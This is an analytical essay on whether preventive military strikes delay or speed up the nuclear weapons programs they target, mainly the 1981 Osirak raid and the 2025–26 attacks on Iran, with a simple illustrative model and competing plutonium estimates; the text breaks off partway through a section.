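# Whether Preventive Strikes Delay or Accelerate the Weapons Programs They Target

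## Preventive strikes and how their effect on a weapons program is measured

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a threat that may arise later. When the threat is a nuclear weapon, the attacker targets what the other state would need to make one, such as a reactor, an enrichment plant or the scientists who run them. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. The best known is Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The most recent are the Israeli and American attacks on Iran in June 2025 and beginning in February 2026.

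Researchers disagree about what preventive strikes achieve. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), a Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, sets out the two positions. Advocates say strikes prevent a state from building nuclear weapons, or at least delay it. Critics say strikes can harden the state's resolve and leave a worse problem behind. Both could be right about the same attack, which may destroy years of work but also persuade the government to triple its spending on the program. Whether the weapon then arrives later or sooner depends on which effect is larger.

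A government deciding whether to strike needs to know, before almost anything else, whether the attack would delay the weapons program or accelerate it. An attack kills people and may start a war. A ten-year delay is a benefit to weigh against that harm, but if the delay is only six months, the government should expect to strike again within the year. An attack that accelerates the program brings closer the weapon it was meant to prevent. Israel still faces this choice with Iran. DeCamp (2026), in *Katz Says Israel Could Launch a ‘Pre-Emptive’ Attack on Iran*, quotes the Israeli defense minister, Israel Katz, threatening a third attack "if necessary", and Stephen N R, in *Israel was ‘a step away’ from attacking Iran*, describes how close Israel has since come to launching one.

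### Preventive and preemptive attack

Katz called the two earlier attacks "preemptive", a term that specialists use more narrowly. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, defines a preemptive attack as one launched in the belief that the enemy is about to attack and that striking first is better than striking second. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. A preventive attack responds to a more distant threat. The attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later, usually because it expects the enemy to grow stronger. RAND classes the Osirak raid as preventive but acknowledges that some cases don't fit neatly into either category. A threat may be years away even though the last chance to stop it may be now, which is how Israel saw Osirak.

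A government that preempts has to judge what the enemy intends to do with forces it already has, whereas a government that attacks preventively bases its case on a guess about when the enemy will have forces that do not exist yet.

International law generally accepts preemption in the strict sense as self-defense and generally rejects prevention. Terry Gill, a scholar of military law, argued in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that the June 2025 attacks had much more in common with preventive war, since Iran showed no open sign of preparing a nuclear attack and negotiations were still going on. *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law*, an essay by another Lieber Institute contributor, finds that the threat was imminent enough to justify self-defense. Whether a strike is lawful does not determine whether it delays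 a weapon.

### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which means plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

The uranium route starts from natural uranium, which is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most programs enrich uranium by turning it into a gas and spinning it at high speed in centrifuges, but Iraq tried another method, electromagnetic separation, in the 1980s. Fuel for power reactors usually contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and material for weapons about 90 percent. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) explains that the same equipment can produce either, depending on how its owners operate it.

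Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes early. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 5 percent enrichment there are 19, and at 20 percent there are four. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) accordingly estimates that reaching 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the effort needed to reach 90 percent. A strike that destroys the centrifuges but misses the stock of partly enriched uranium therefore leaves most of the completed enrichment work intact.

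The plutonium route to a weapon starts in a reactor, where uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then chemically separates the plutonium from the used fuel. The yield depends heavily on the type of reactor. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, notes that a light-water reactor has few neutrons to spare and makes plutonium less efficiently than a gas-graphite one. Its operators can raise the output by putting extra uranium in the core or in a blanket around it, but anyone working in the building would be likely to notice.

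Estimates of how long either route takes depend on how much material a bomb needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, uses a planning figure called the significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures include an allowance for manufacturing losses. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American advocacy group, that they are about eight times too high. If that is right, 3 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, and published estimates of the time to produce "one bomb's worth" are too long.

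Weaponization, the work of turning fissile material into a working bomb, takes additional time. For a uranium bomb, engineers convert the enriched gas to powder and the powder to metal, then shape the metal into a core. In an implosion design, they surround the core with high explosive that squeezes it rapidly and evenly until a chain reaction takes hold. A weapon for a missile must also be small and light enough for the missile to carry. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else built and tested could turn highly enriched uranium metal into finished parts in seven to ten days, but few new proliferators would be that prepared. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) cites a 2022 US estimate that Iran would have needed about a year for weaponization. In 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, told Congress it would take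 "several months", but he did not give the assumptions behind the figure.

### What inspectors can see

The IAEA uses safeguards, which are inspections and monitoring, to check that nuclear material is not going into weapons. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a government declares its nuclear material and related facilities. Inspectors compare the government's records with their own measurements, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. A government can falsify records or replace real fuel with dummies, but a large diversion is hard to hide for long. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Response to Bulletin Iran article*, Iran could not divert safeguarded enriched uranium for more than a few weeks without detection.

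Weaponization is harder to see, since much of it involves no nuclear material. In the same institute's worst case, Iran works secretly on the weapon for four months before it touches the uranium. Estimates can also miss undeclared enrichment plants. The well-known estimate that the 2015 nuclear deal kept Iran a year away from a bomb's worth of uranium assumed that Iran would use its declared plants. The Congressional Research Service points out that the US government thought Iran was more likely to use covert ones.

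### Three meanings of delay

An official who announces that a strike has set a program back two years may be talking about any of three things.

One measure is reconstitution time, which is how long the target needs to rebuild what the attack destroyed. It is the easiest measure to estimate from photographs of the damage but the least informative, because the state may not need to rebuild the plant. It may have spare centrifuges in storage, or it may switch to the other route to fissile material.

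Another measure is breakout time, the time a state needs to make enough fissile material for one bomb. Negotiators like it because they can calculate it from the number of centrifuges and the size and enrichment of the stockpile. It doesn't include the time needed to build the bomb itself.

An attacker ultimately cares about how long its target would need to build a usable weapon, and estimates of that time depend heavily on what counts as usable. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that before the June 2025 attacks, American intelligence thought Iran would need one or two weeks for the uranium and at least three more months for a weapon it could deliver. Israel's Mossad thought Iran could have a crude device in 15 days. The two governments shared intelligence, and much of the gap between their estimates arose because the Americans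 were timing a deliverable weapon and the Israelis a crude one.

These measures can change separately. A state can enrich uranium and work on the bomb's other parts at the same time, in which case the slower job determines when the first weapon is ready. The Arms Control Association estimated that before June 2025 Iran could have made enough material for several bombs within a week and built warheads in perhaps six months. If a strike on such a state lengthened the week to three months, breakout time would be about thirteen times as long. But the first weapon might barely be delayed, because enrichment would still finish before most of the other work. An attacker who reported only the change in breakout time would greatly overstate the delay.

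None of the three measures shows whether the state has decided to build a weapon. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) treats the capacity to build one as a spectrum, from a uranium mine and a small research reactor to large enrichment plants and suitable missiles. A state can move far along this spectrum and then hedge, which means keeping the ability to build a bomb quickly without deciding to build one. Iran's breakout time fell from about a year to three to six months between 2019 and mid-2020, but the Arms Control Association saw no sign that Iran's leaders had moved toward building a bomb. American intelligence agencies still judged in 2025 that Iran was not building one.

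The dispute over preventive strikes is about counterfactual delay, which is the date a state gets a weapon after a strike minus the date it would have got one without the strike. A negative delay means the strike accelerated the program. Only the first date can be observed, and only if the state eventually gets a weapon.

### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and comes from no study. Let W be the work that remains before a state has a weapon. Let s be its effort, in people and money, and e its efficiency, the progress it gets from each unit of effort. The time left is then

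T = W / (s·e)

A strike changes this in three places. It destroys things, which adds an amount of work D. It alters the leaders' determination, which multiplies effort by m. And it forces the program into hiding, which multiplies efficiency by c, a number below 1 if secrecy slows the work. The time left after the strike is

T′ = (W + D) / (m·s·c·e)

The strike delays the weapon if T′ is greater than T. Since s·e appears in both expressions it cancels, and the condition becomes

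(W + D) / W > m·c

The left side is the proportion by which the strike increased the work required, and the right side is the proportion by which the pace of work changed. For example, a state with W = 10 and s·e = 1 is ten years from a weapon. If a strike destroys five years' worth of work (D = 5) and secrecy reduces the program's efficiency by two-fifths (c = 0.6), the result depends on m.

| Effort after the strike | Years to a weapon | Counterfactual delay |
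|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (m = 1) | 25 | +15 years |
| Doubled (m = 2) | 12.5 | +2.5 years |
| Multiplied by 2.5 | 10 | none |
| Tripled (m = 3) | 8.3 | −1.7 years |

The physical damage is the same in every row. An attacker can photograph much of it within days, but m and c emerge over years inside a state that now has more reason to hide them.

There is some evidence on each term. D shrinks when the target has dispersed or hidden its sites and when its own engineers can rebuild. For these reasons, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) doubted in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that bombing Iran would accomplish much. Bombs also can't remove what the surviving scientists know. On efficiency, CSIS mentions paranoia, bureaucratic friction, the loss of knowledge when scientists are killed, and trouble buying parts, but concedes that technical estimates can hardly account for them.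 On effort, Reiter reports that Iraq's program had 400 scientists before the Osirak raid and 7,000 at its later height. That is far more than a tripling, but a headcount does not show how productive the new scientists were or how many Iraq would have hired without the raid.

Effort can also fall after a strike if leaders conclude that the project costs too much. If m drops to zero, the state never builds the weapon. The model leaves out repeated strikes and treats the program as a single line of work, when it is really several in parallel.

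If a state is making no effort toward a weapon, s = 0 and the formula correctly has no finite answer, because the state has no completion date for a strike to push back. A strike can still destroy any reactor or centrifuges the state owns. But if the attack leads its leaders to start a weapons program, the state gains a completion date it did not have before, so the strike can only have brought the weapon nearer.

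Real cases are seldom this simple, because a state that is hedging today might have decided to build a weapon later even without a strike. Suppose that the state in the example has no weapons program, and that a strike makes its leaders begin one at once, with s·e = 1 before the loss from secrecy. With D and c as before, they have a weapon in 25 years. If they would otherwise have waited five years and then taken ten to build it, the strike has delayed the weapon by ten years. If they would have waited twenty years and then taken ten, the strike has brought it forward by five. The attack and the response are the same in both cases. The difference is when the leaders would have decided to build without the strike, which nobody can observe once it has happened.

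## The view that bombing Osirak pushed Iraq to seek the bomb

Scholars have argued longest over the case of Iraq. After Israeli jets destroyed the Osirak reactor in 1981, many American and Israeli officials came to see the raid as the model of a successful preventive strike. Three political scientists have challenged that view. Dan Reiter argued in 2005 that the raid did not substantially delay an Iraqi bomb and may have hastened it. Richard Betts, in *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006), found no evidence of any delay. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), argued that Iraq had no nuclear weapons program until the raid provoked one.

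Soon after the raid, on August 17, 1981, the State Department's intelligence branch wrote that the bombing had set Iraq back temporarily but might have heightened its interest in eventually acquiring a weapon, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021). The journalists Shyam Bhatia and Daniel McGrory made a similar case in a book that The Washington Times reviewed in 2000, arguing that the raid had taught Saddam Hussein to hide his nuclear work and spread it over hundreds of research units.

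### What Israel bombed

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which it promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. In the mid-1970s, it asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused and instead sold it a 70-megawatt research reactor whose core sat in a pool of ordinary water. The French called this reactor Osirak, and the Iraqis called it Tammuz.

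Israel tried diplomacy, press leaks, sabotage and assassination before bombing the reactor. In *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, published by the Arms Control Association, former State Department official Bennett Ramberg describes the final debate. Prime Minister Menachem Begin wanted to attack before the reactor started up, to avoid spreading radioactive material. At a cabinet meeting in October 1980, several of his colleagues, including General Yehoshua Saguy, the head of military intelligence, questioned whether Iraq could build a weapon at all.

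On June 7, 1981, eight F-16s flew through Jordanian and Saudi airspace to Osirak and bombed the reactor in less than two minutes. Jeffrey Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* reports that ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died. About two hours later Saguy briefed American attachés, whose cable, *Israel Air Force Makes Long Range Strike* (1981), records the pilots' claim that they had totally destroyed the reactor. The claim somewhat overstated the damage. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021) describes the reactor as "partially destroyed", and although it never ran, Iraqi engineers later planned to salvage its heat exchangers, pumps and generators for another reactor.

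### How much plutonium the reactor could have made

How much the raid delayed Iraq depends partly on how much plutonium the reactor would have produced. It was a light-water reactor, the less efficient type for making plutonium, and the governments involved made very different estimates of its yearly output. Reiter says the most sophisticated bomb design would need 5 kilograms, but Iraq may not have been able to build that design. A cruder bomb would need more, so the table below also gives the time needed to produce 8 kilograms, the IAEA's planning figure.

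| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to 5 kg | Time to 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | about 1 kg | 5 years | 8 years |
| Iraq | about 2 kg | 2.5 years | 4 years |
| France | about 4 kg | 15 months | 2 years |
| Israel | about 8 kg | 7.5 months | 1 year |

These estimates start when the reactor begins running and assume no interference. They exclude the time needed to separate the plutonium and build the bomb. Other estimates were longer. Shortly after the raid, the Congressional Research Service estimated that Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to produce enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

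Much of the eightfold spread in the estimates may come from different assumptions about what Iraq would risk, rather than from disagreement about physics. The CIA calculated that a blanket of uranium around the core could raise plutonium output from 1 kilogram a year to 10, cutting the time to produce 5 kilograms from five years to six months. Its analysts strongly believed that Iraq would have struggled to build a blanket without the IAEA or the French noticing. The reactor was therefore a poor source of plutonium mainly if somebody was watching it, so Reiter's technical argument depends on his argument about inspections more than it first appears to.

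Mahdi Obeidi, one of the Iraqi scientists, later reported that the reactor also had flaws in its aluminum pipes that would have cost some $25 million to repair. France had agreed to supply uranium enriched to 93 percent and shipped about 12 kilograms in 1980, but by then it had developed a fuel called Caramel, enriched to about 7 percent, and wanted to supply that instead. Caramel could not serve as the core of a bomb and, in Reiter's account, was less suitable for making plutonium. In December 1981 France decided that any rebuilt reactor would get only Caramel.

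That decision came six months after the raid and may have resulted from it. If so, an account of what would have happened without the raid shouldn't include it. Reiter answers that France had wanted the change since the late 1970s, and that François Mitterrand, who was stricter about nuclear exports, became president in May 1981, before the bombing. His explanation is plausible, but nobody has found documents that settle the question.

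Betts objects that Iraq also needed a reprocessing plant to use Osirak's plutonium on a significant scale, and it had made no move toward building one. Iraq did have Italian-supplied "hot cells", shielded rooms in which technicians can handle and reprocess radioactive fuel. These would have allowed Iraq to separate some plutonium, so the lack of a plant limited production but did not rule it out.

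The Harvard physicist Richard Wilson inspected the ruins in 1982 and concluded that the reactor was unsuited to making bombs. In RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012), he was still challenging any scientist to show him how Iraq could have used it to make one. Braut-Hegghammer argues in her Belfer Center policy brief that Iraq wanted such a reactor because it would teach Iraqi scientists skills they would need if Iraq later acquired a better reactor, free of inspections. If so, the bombing destroyed a training facility of military value rather than a plutonium factory.

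The fuel was a more direct danger. Its 12 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 93 percent, contained about 11 kilograms of uranium-235, less than half of the IAEA's planning figure for a bomb but several times the 3 kilograms that the Natural Resources Defense Council considers enough. The raid left this fuel in Iraq, and in 1990 Saddam's scientists tried to use it for a bomb.

### Whether inspectors would have caught Iraq cheating

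Under Iraq's contract with France, French technicians were to help run the reactor until 1989, staying on site continuously and filing daily reports. IAEA inspectors came every two weeks to a month. Making enough plutonium for one weapon would have required some 1,200 movements of radioactive uranium rods in and out of the pool. Each rod was about a meter long and weighed up to 20 kilograms. The operators would also have had to shut the reactor down, rearrange the core to hide what they had done, and falsify the records.

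Even if the technicians had missed all this, the reactor would have used more fuel than research required. France supplied the fuel and had pledged to stop if Iraq misused the reactor. Imad Khadduri, another of the Iraqi scientists, called the idea of secretly making plutonium there "delusional". He said that expelling the foreigners would not have helped, because Iraq would soon have run out of fresh fuel.

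The best-known skeptic was Roger Richter, a former IAEA official who testified to a House subcommittee after the raid. He said the inspection plans did not include cameras in the reactor. Reiter replies that the IAEA had not yet drawn up the detailed arrangements for the reactor, which wasn't running, and would very likely have installed cameras before it started up. Richter's critics also noted that the agency had never assigned him to Iraq.

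Richter and others suggested several ways Iraq could evade the inspectors. It could shut them out on a pretext, as it had in 1980, when it refused them access for some months after an Iranian air raid on the site. Reiter points out that some French technicians stayed then and had access to the fuel, and that the IAEA later accounted for all of it. Another worry was that inspectors might have no right to enter the hot cells. Reiter answers that cameras and technicians would probably have seen the fuel leave the reactor, and that foreigners regularly worked near the cells.

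The skeptics' most practical suggestion was that Iraq could make plutonium between inspections. It could black out the cameras by citing wartime needs, as it had blacked out the site in January 1981, and research reactor operators often remove irradiated material for ordinary reasons. Reiter again responds by pointing to the resident technicians and the fuel accounts.

His replies are good as long as the French stay, but Time's *Attack* reports that they evacuated most of their 150 technicians early in the war with Iran and returned after the fighting stalled. Their contractual role also ended in 1989, two years before the Gulf War. From then on, the case would have rested on the IAEA and on France's control of new fuel. Since the reactor never operated, all of this evidence is prediction about an untested system.

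IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's secret enrichment program throughout the 1980s, but they were inspecting the sites Iraq declared and the program was elsewhere, so their failure is not strong evidence against safeguards at a declared reactor. In *Osirak Revisited*, Jeffrey Lewis (2005) says he would rather Iraq have had a plutonium reactor under safeguards than a clandestine enrichment program. His comparison is fair if the raid caused the secret program. If Saddam would have started one anyway, Iraq without the raid would have had both the reactor and the secret program.

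### What Saddam did next

Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, was in detention when Israel bombed Osirak. The regime had arrested him after he protested a colleague's arrest. According to Reiter, Saddam brought him back in September 1981 to work on the nuclear program, which Jafar later ran. The Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program* quotes Wilson as saying Jafar was released in early July. Both dates are within three months of the raid.

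Jafar's memoir contains the most direct evidence of motive. He recalls Saddam asking why Israel could have nuclear weapons when Iraq could not, and saying that Iraq could not hold off Israeli aggression without a deterrent. Saddam told him that Iraq would recover from the bombing and build a weapon in secret, and said, "From today, that's our goal." Jafar published these recollections more than twenty years later, though other Iraqi scientists also date the change in Iraq's goal to just after the raid.

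Saddam considered leaving the NPT. Jafar talked him out of it, arguing that withdrawal would confirm what Iraq's enemies suspected and that Iraq should stay in and learn to deceive them. The IAEA could then verify that Osirak was in ruins, and outsiders could conclude that Iraq's nuclear ambitions had ended with the reactor. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse industrial plants, mask their heat, and build walls designed to blow away in an attack and leave the frame standing for quick repair. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist who later defected, thought the raid had relieved Saddam of his problems with the treaty.

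After losing the reactor, Iraq turned to enriching uranium. It worked secretly on several methods at once, mainly electromagnetic separation and centrifuges. In 1991 American-led forces bombed the nuclear sites they knew about, and UN inspectors then found a large infrastructure that, as Betts notes, Western intelligence had known nothing about.

Saddam faced other pressures in 1981 besides the raid. Iraq had been at war with Iran since the previous September, and Reiter himself says that Iran's revolution had increased Iraq's interest in a bomb. The Independent partly attributes the end of Iraq's work with European nuclear firms to the war. Accounts also differ on how quickly Iraq changed course. The CIA's 2004 Duelfer Report, which Lewis quotes, dates the more clandestine enrichment effort to "the mid-1980s" and attributes it both to the raid and to Iraq's failure to replace the reactor.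 Iraq spent some of the intervening years trying to get France to rebuild Osirak, with an offer of Saudi money. It therefore probably had not given up on Osirak in June 1981, unless it wanted the rebuilt reactor only for training or cover.

### Where the growth figures come from

Reiter reports that the program's funding rose from $400 million to $10 billion as its staff grew from 400 scientists to 7,000. Writers on the subject often quote these figures, which are the most striking evidence that the raid backfired but apparently come from a television interview.

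On February 7, 2003, six weeks before the United States invaded Iraq, Hamza said on CNN's debate program *Crossfire* that 400 "scientists and technologists" had been running the program, and that Iraq had invested $400 million when Israel bombed the reactor. Afterward, he said, "we became 7,000 with a $10 billion investment" in a secret enrichment program (*National Terrorism Alert Goes Up; Interview With Saddam's Bomb Maker*, CNN, 2003).

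The comparison is much looser than Reiter's sentence suggests. Iraq had already spent the $400 million, apparently on the French reactor and the Italian equipment among other things, and neither sum is an annual budget. Hamza gave no date for the figure of 7,000 and did not say that all of them were scientists. +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi* quotes a count of 5,000 people for the secret program, code-named PC3. A count of "people" could include guards, drivers and construction workers.

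Hamza is also a disputed witness. Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law, who defected in 1995, called him a "professional liar" and said some of his documents were fakes. Khadduri and the former weapons inspector Scott Ritter said Hamza had done little weapons work. David Albright, another former inspector, wrote an article with him but later concluded that he had begun to exaggerate his experiences. Richard Perle and James Woolsey, both former senior American officials, defended him. Reiter describes this dispute in a note. He also cites Jafar's memoir for the growth figures. Jafar was in a much better position to know, but the note doesn't show which figures come from him and which from Hamza.

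In the same interview, Hamza was asked whether Iraq would have had a bomb by 1991 if Israel had left the reactor alone. He replied that "we were going to have one anyway, yes, by 1990," which the raid's critics do not accept. Reiter takes this to mean by 1990 without the raid, and finds it implausible because a much smaller staff would have had to solve the design problems faster. He may be right, but he is using Hamza's figures for the program's growth to reject Hamza's date for the bomb. Much of this history depends on which parts of Hamza's testimony one believes.

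Taken literally, these figures mean that the staff grew 17.5-fold and funding 25-fold. If useful effort had grown even half as much as the staff, the program would have done as much work in one year as the old program did in almost nine. Yet by August 1990 Iraq had only one working centrifuge. Either most of the new staff contributed little, or the program had achieved almost nothing before 1981.

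### Whether Iraq already had a weapons program

Braut-Hegghammer believes Iraq had almost no nuclear weapons effort before the raid, while Reiter believes the raid enlarged an effort that was already under way. In his account, Iraq began to consider nuclear weapons as early as 1971, out of fear of Israel's. In September 1975 Saddam, then vice president, publicly called the French reactors a first step toward an Arab atomic weapon. In December 1979, by then president, he directly ordered his scientists to break Iraq's treaty commitments and build one.

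Braut-Hegghammer, quoted in Ramberg's article for the Arms Control Association, judged Iraq's pursuit of a weapon before the raid "both directionless and disorganized". The program lacked large facilities outside the reach of inspectors, consistent political direction and basic organizational resources. Iraq had no separate staff or budget for making a bomb. After the raid it had both, along with a clear instruction from Saddam.

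The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Captured Iraqi records show that Saddam repeatedly told aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons. He could have wanted a bomb, and even ordered one, without creating the organization to build it, and he had imprisoned two of his senior nuclear scientists. The dispute is over the 1979 order, for which Reiter's source is Hamza's memoir. Braut-Hegghammer's account relies partly on interviews conducted after 2003 with Jafar and other scientists, who took part in a secret breach of a treaty and so have some reason to date its start as late as they can. Khadduri's memoir had also dated the start of the weapons program to after the raid. Reiter thought in 2005 that this was probably an overstatement, but in 2011 Braut-Hegghammer reached a conclusion close to Khadduri's.

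What Iraq would have done without the raid depends on whether Saddam had already ordered a bomb. If he had, his scientists would have tried to use Osirak, been obstructed by inspectors, and eventually moved the work somewhere secret. Reiter concedes that this might have happened, and says only that the raid probably made it happen earlier. On that view, the raid sped up the secret program by however many years Iraq would have spent failing at Osirak. If there was no weapons program before the raid, Iraq might have gone much longer without starting one, and the raid did far more harm.

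But unlike Reiter and Betts, Braut-Hegghammer also credits the raid with forcing Iraq onto a more difficult and time-consuming technical route. Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*, report from her article that the need for secrecy also slowed the work. They quote her conclusion that the attack had "mixed effects", the most important being "a transformation and intensification" of Iraq's efforts. They also note her warning that the Iraqi case was unique and a poor basis for predicting the effects of an attack elsewhere.

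Her concession is hard to reconcile with the rest of her argument. If Osirak was never going to supply plutonium for weapons, the raid did not push Iraq off a plutonium route it was already following. The raid can only have put Iraq on a slower route than one it might have taken later, with a second reactor and scientists trained at Osirak. Iraq began planning such a reactor, Project 182, in 1985, after France had declined to rebuild Osirak, but dropped it around 1988 without getting beyond theoretical studies. Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid, argues that enrichment consumed resources that a secret reactor could have used. Reiter doubts that Iraq would have begun one so early if it had still had Osirak.

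### How close Iraq was by 1991

The enrichment program performed badly for most of its first six years. Scientists were afraid to admit failure, so unproductive projects continued, and Iraq lost years on the electromagnetic method. Hussein Kamal intervened in late 1987 and allowed the program to pursue other methods. Braut-Hegghammer's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* says Kamal broke Saddam's "cardinal rule" by seeking sensitive help from abroad. Over the decade Iraq obtained centrifuge technology from West Germany, a separation plant built by Yugoslavs, and a high-speed Japanese camera useful for studying explosions.

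By August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait, it had the equipment to make more centrifuges and a plan for 1,000 of them. Jafar estimated that year that they would be ready in 1993 or 1994. By then Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb and could have begun making 10 kilograms of enriched uranium a year. Albright later estimated that, with the electromagnetic program included, Iraq could have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and made 55 kilograms a year by 1997. He treats 55 kilograms as enough for three bombs, so Jafar's 10 kilograms a year would have been enough for a little over half a bomb.

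After the invasion of Kuwait, Saddam ordered his scientists to take a shortcut by building about 50 centrifuges, using them to enrich 14 kilograms of uranium from 80 to 93 percent, and combining it with the 12 kilograms France had sent in 1980. Some UN inspectors thought this could have produced an explosive device as early as mid-1991. Reiter doubts it, because in the spring of 1991 Iraq still could not produce the uranium gas that the centrifuges needed, had not built the centrifuges, and had unsolved problems with the bomb, including the explosive lenses that squeeze the core and the device that starts the chain reaction.

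Even the raid's critics disagree about how close Iraq was to a bomb in 1991. Betts calls Iraq "very close" and suggests that Saddam might have had a weapon if he had waited another year to invade Kuwait. Braut-Hegghammer puts Iraq "on the threshold", but according to VCDNP, a Vienna research center that hosted a seminar on her later book, she thinks the program could have succeeded during the 1990s without the invasion. Fields gives a date in the mid-to-late 1990s. The political scientist Jacques Hymans doubts that Iraq was close at all, and blames much of the failure on Saddam's heavy-handed treatment of his scientists. The state of the program in 1990 supports the later dates better than Betts's estimate, which would have required almost everything in the emergency plan to work the first time.

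The bomb-design problems also weaken the claim that the raid brought an Iraqi weapon nearer. If designing the bomb took longer than producing the uranium, getting uranium earlier would have helped Iraq little, and the raid could have hastened the first bomb only if it also led Saddam to put more people on the design. Reiter uses the same problems to show that Iraq would have had no weapon by 1991 even without the raid, since a plutonium bomb needs explosive lenses as much as a uranium bomb does. That is a good reply to anyone who credits the raid with keeping nuclear weapons out of the Gulf War.

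To show that the raid accelerated the bomb, its three critics would need to estimate when Iraq would have had one without the raid, and that date would have to fall later than the mid-1990s. None of them gives such a date. Jafar's estimate implies that the secret program, which began in September 1981, needed 12 or 13 years to produce material for one bomb. If Saddam would otherwise have begun the same program in 1985, at the same pace, he would have had the material in 1997 or 1998, so the raid brought that date forward by about four years. If he would have begun in 1982 anyway, the raid brought it forward by a year at most, and an Iraq that still had its French reactor and French-trained physicists might have found a faster way.

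## The view that bombing Osirak kept Iraq from the bomb

Iraq never got a nuclear weapon, and defenders of the Osirak raid give Israel much of the credit. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making "our job easier in Desert Storm". Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's *The Israeli Bombing of Osiraq Reconsidered* (2004) the best-argued case for the raid and answers it at length.

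Defenders of this view argue that Israel destroyed Iraq's quickest way to get plutonium when it bombed Osirak. France never rebuilt the reactor, so Iraq had to enrich uranium instead, which was harder. Iraq still had no bomb in January 1991, when an American-led coalition went to war with it, and in the defenders' account the war and the inspections that followed ended the program. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council staff, wrote in *The Persian Puzzle* (2004) that the raid only delayed Saddam Hussein's pursuit of a bomb, but that it was "just enough of a delay to prevent him from ever acquiring one."

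### How long a delay the argument requires

Barak's figure of a 15-year delay is hard to defend. By most estimates, Iraq would have had enough uranium for its first bomb between 1993 and 1995 if it had not gone to war in 1991. A 15-year delay would mean that, without the raid, Iraq would have had the material between 1978 and 1980, before the reactor was finished. David Albright, the former inspector, reports on the website exportcontrols.info that the head of Iraq's centrifuge program gave him a later date, doubting that its 1,000 machines would be running before 1997 or 1998. Subtracting 15 years from that date gives 1982 or 1983, which is possible only if Israel's high estimate of the reactor's output was right and nobody interfered. Barak may simply have been counting the years Iraq went without a bomb.

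In *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (2005), Peter Ford, a US Air Force pilot who had interviewed senior Israeli policymakers, credits the raid with delaying an Iraqi bomb by at least five to ten years. If Iraq was heading for a bomb in 1995, that delay implies it would have had one between 1985 and 1990 without the raid. Ford doesn't think the raid changed Saddam's mind. He expects a state that suffers such an attack to restart its program "as soon as it clears the rubble".

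Pollack's argument requires much less than 15 years, because a delay gives other events time to end the program. Suppose that each year there is a chance h that a war, a coup or a treaty will do so. If a strike delays the weapon by d years, the chance that such an event occurs in the extra time is

1 − (1 − h)^d

If h is 5 percent, a one-year delay gives a 5 percent chance that the weapon never arrives, a five-year delay gives 23 percent, and a ten-year delay gives 40 percent. Conversely, a strike that brings the weapon forward by five years loses a 23 percent chance that it would never have arrived.

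In Iraq's case, the event was Saddam's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) concludes that without the invasion, Iraq would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s. Israel couldn't have foreseen the invasion in 1981, so the outcome was partly luck, though any government that strikes to buy time is counting on some such event.

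But a delay prevents a bomb only if it lasts until something else stops the program, as the Gulf War did in Iraq. If Iraq would otherwise have had a bomb in 1988, even a three-year delay was enough. If it would have had one in 1993, the war would have stopped it with or without the raid, assuming Saddam still invaded Kuwait. Neither the raid nor the acceleration its critics describe would then have affected whether Iraq got the bomb. Pollack is right only if Iraq could have built a bomb by about January 1991 had there been no raid.

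### The plutonium and fuel that Iraq lost

Tamsett estimates that the reactor could have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for three bombs. That figure is about three times Israel's estimate and 25 times the CIA's. Reiter replies that the real output would probably have been much lower.

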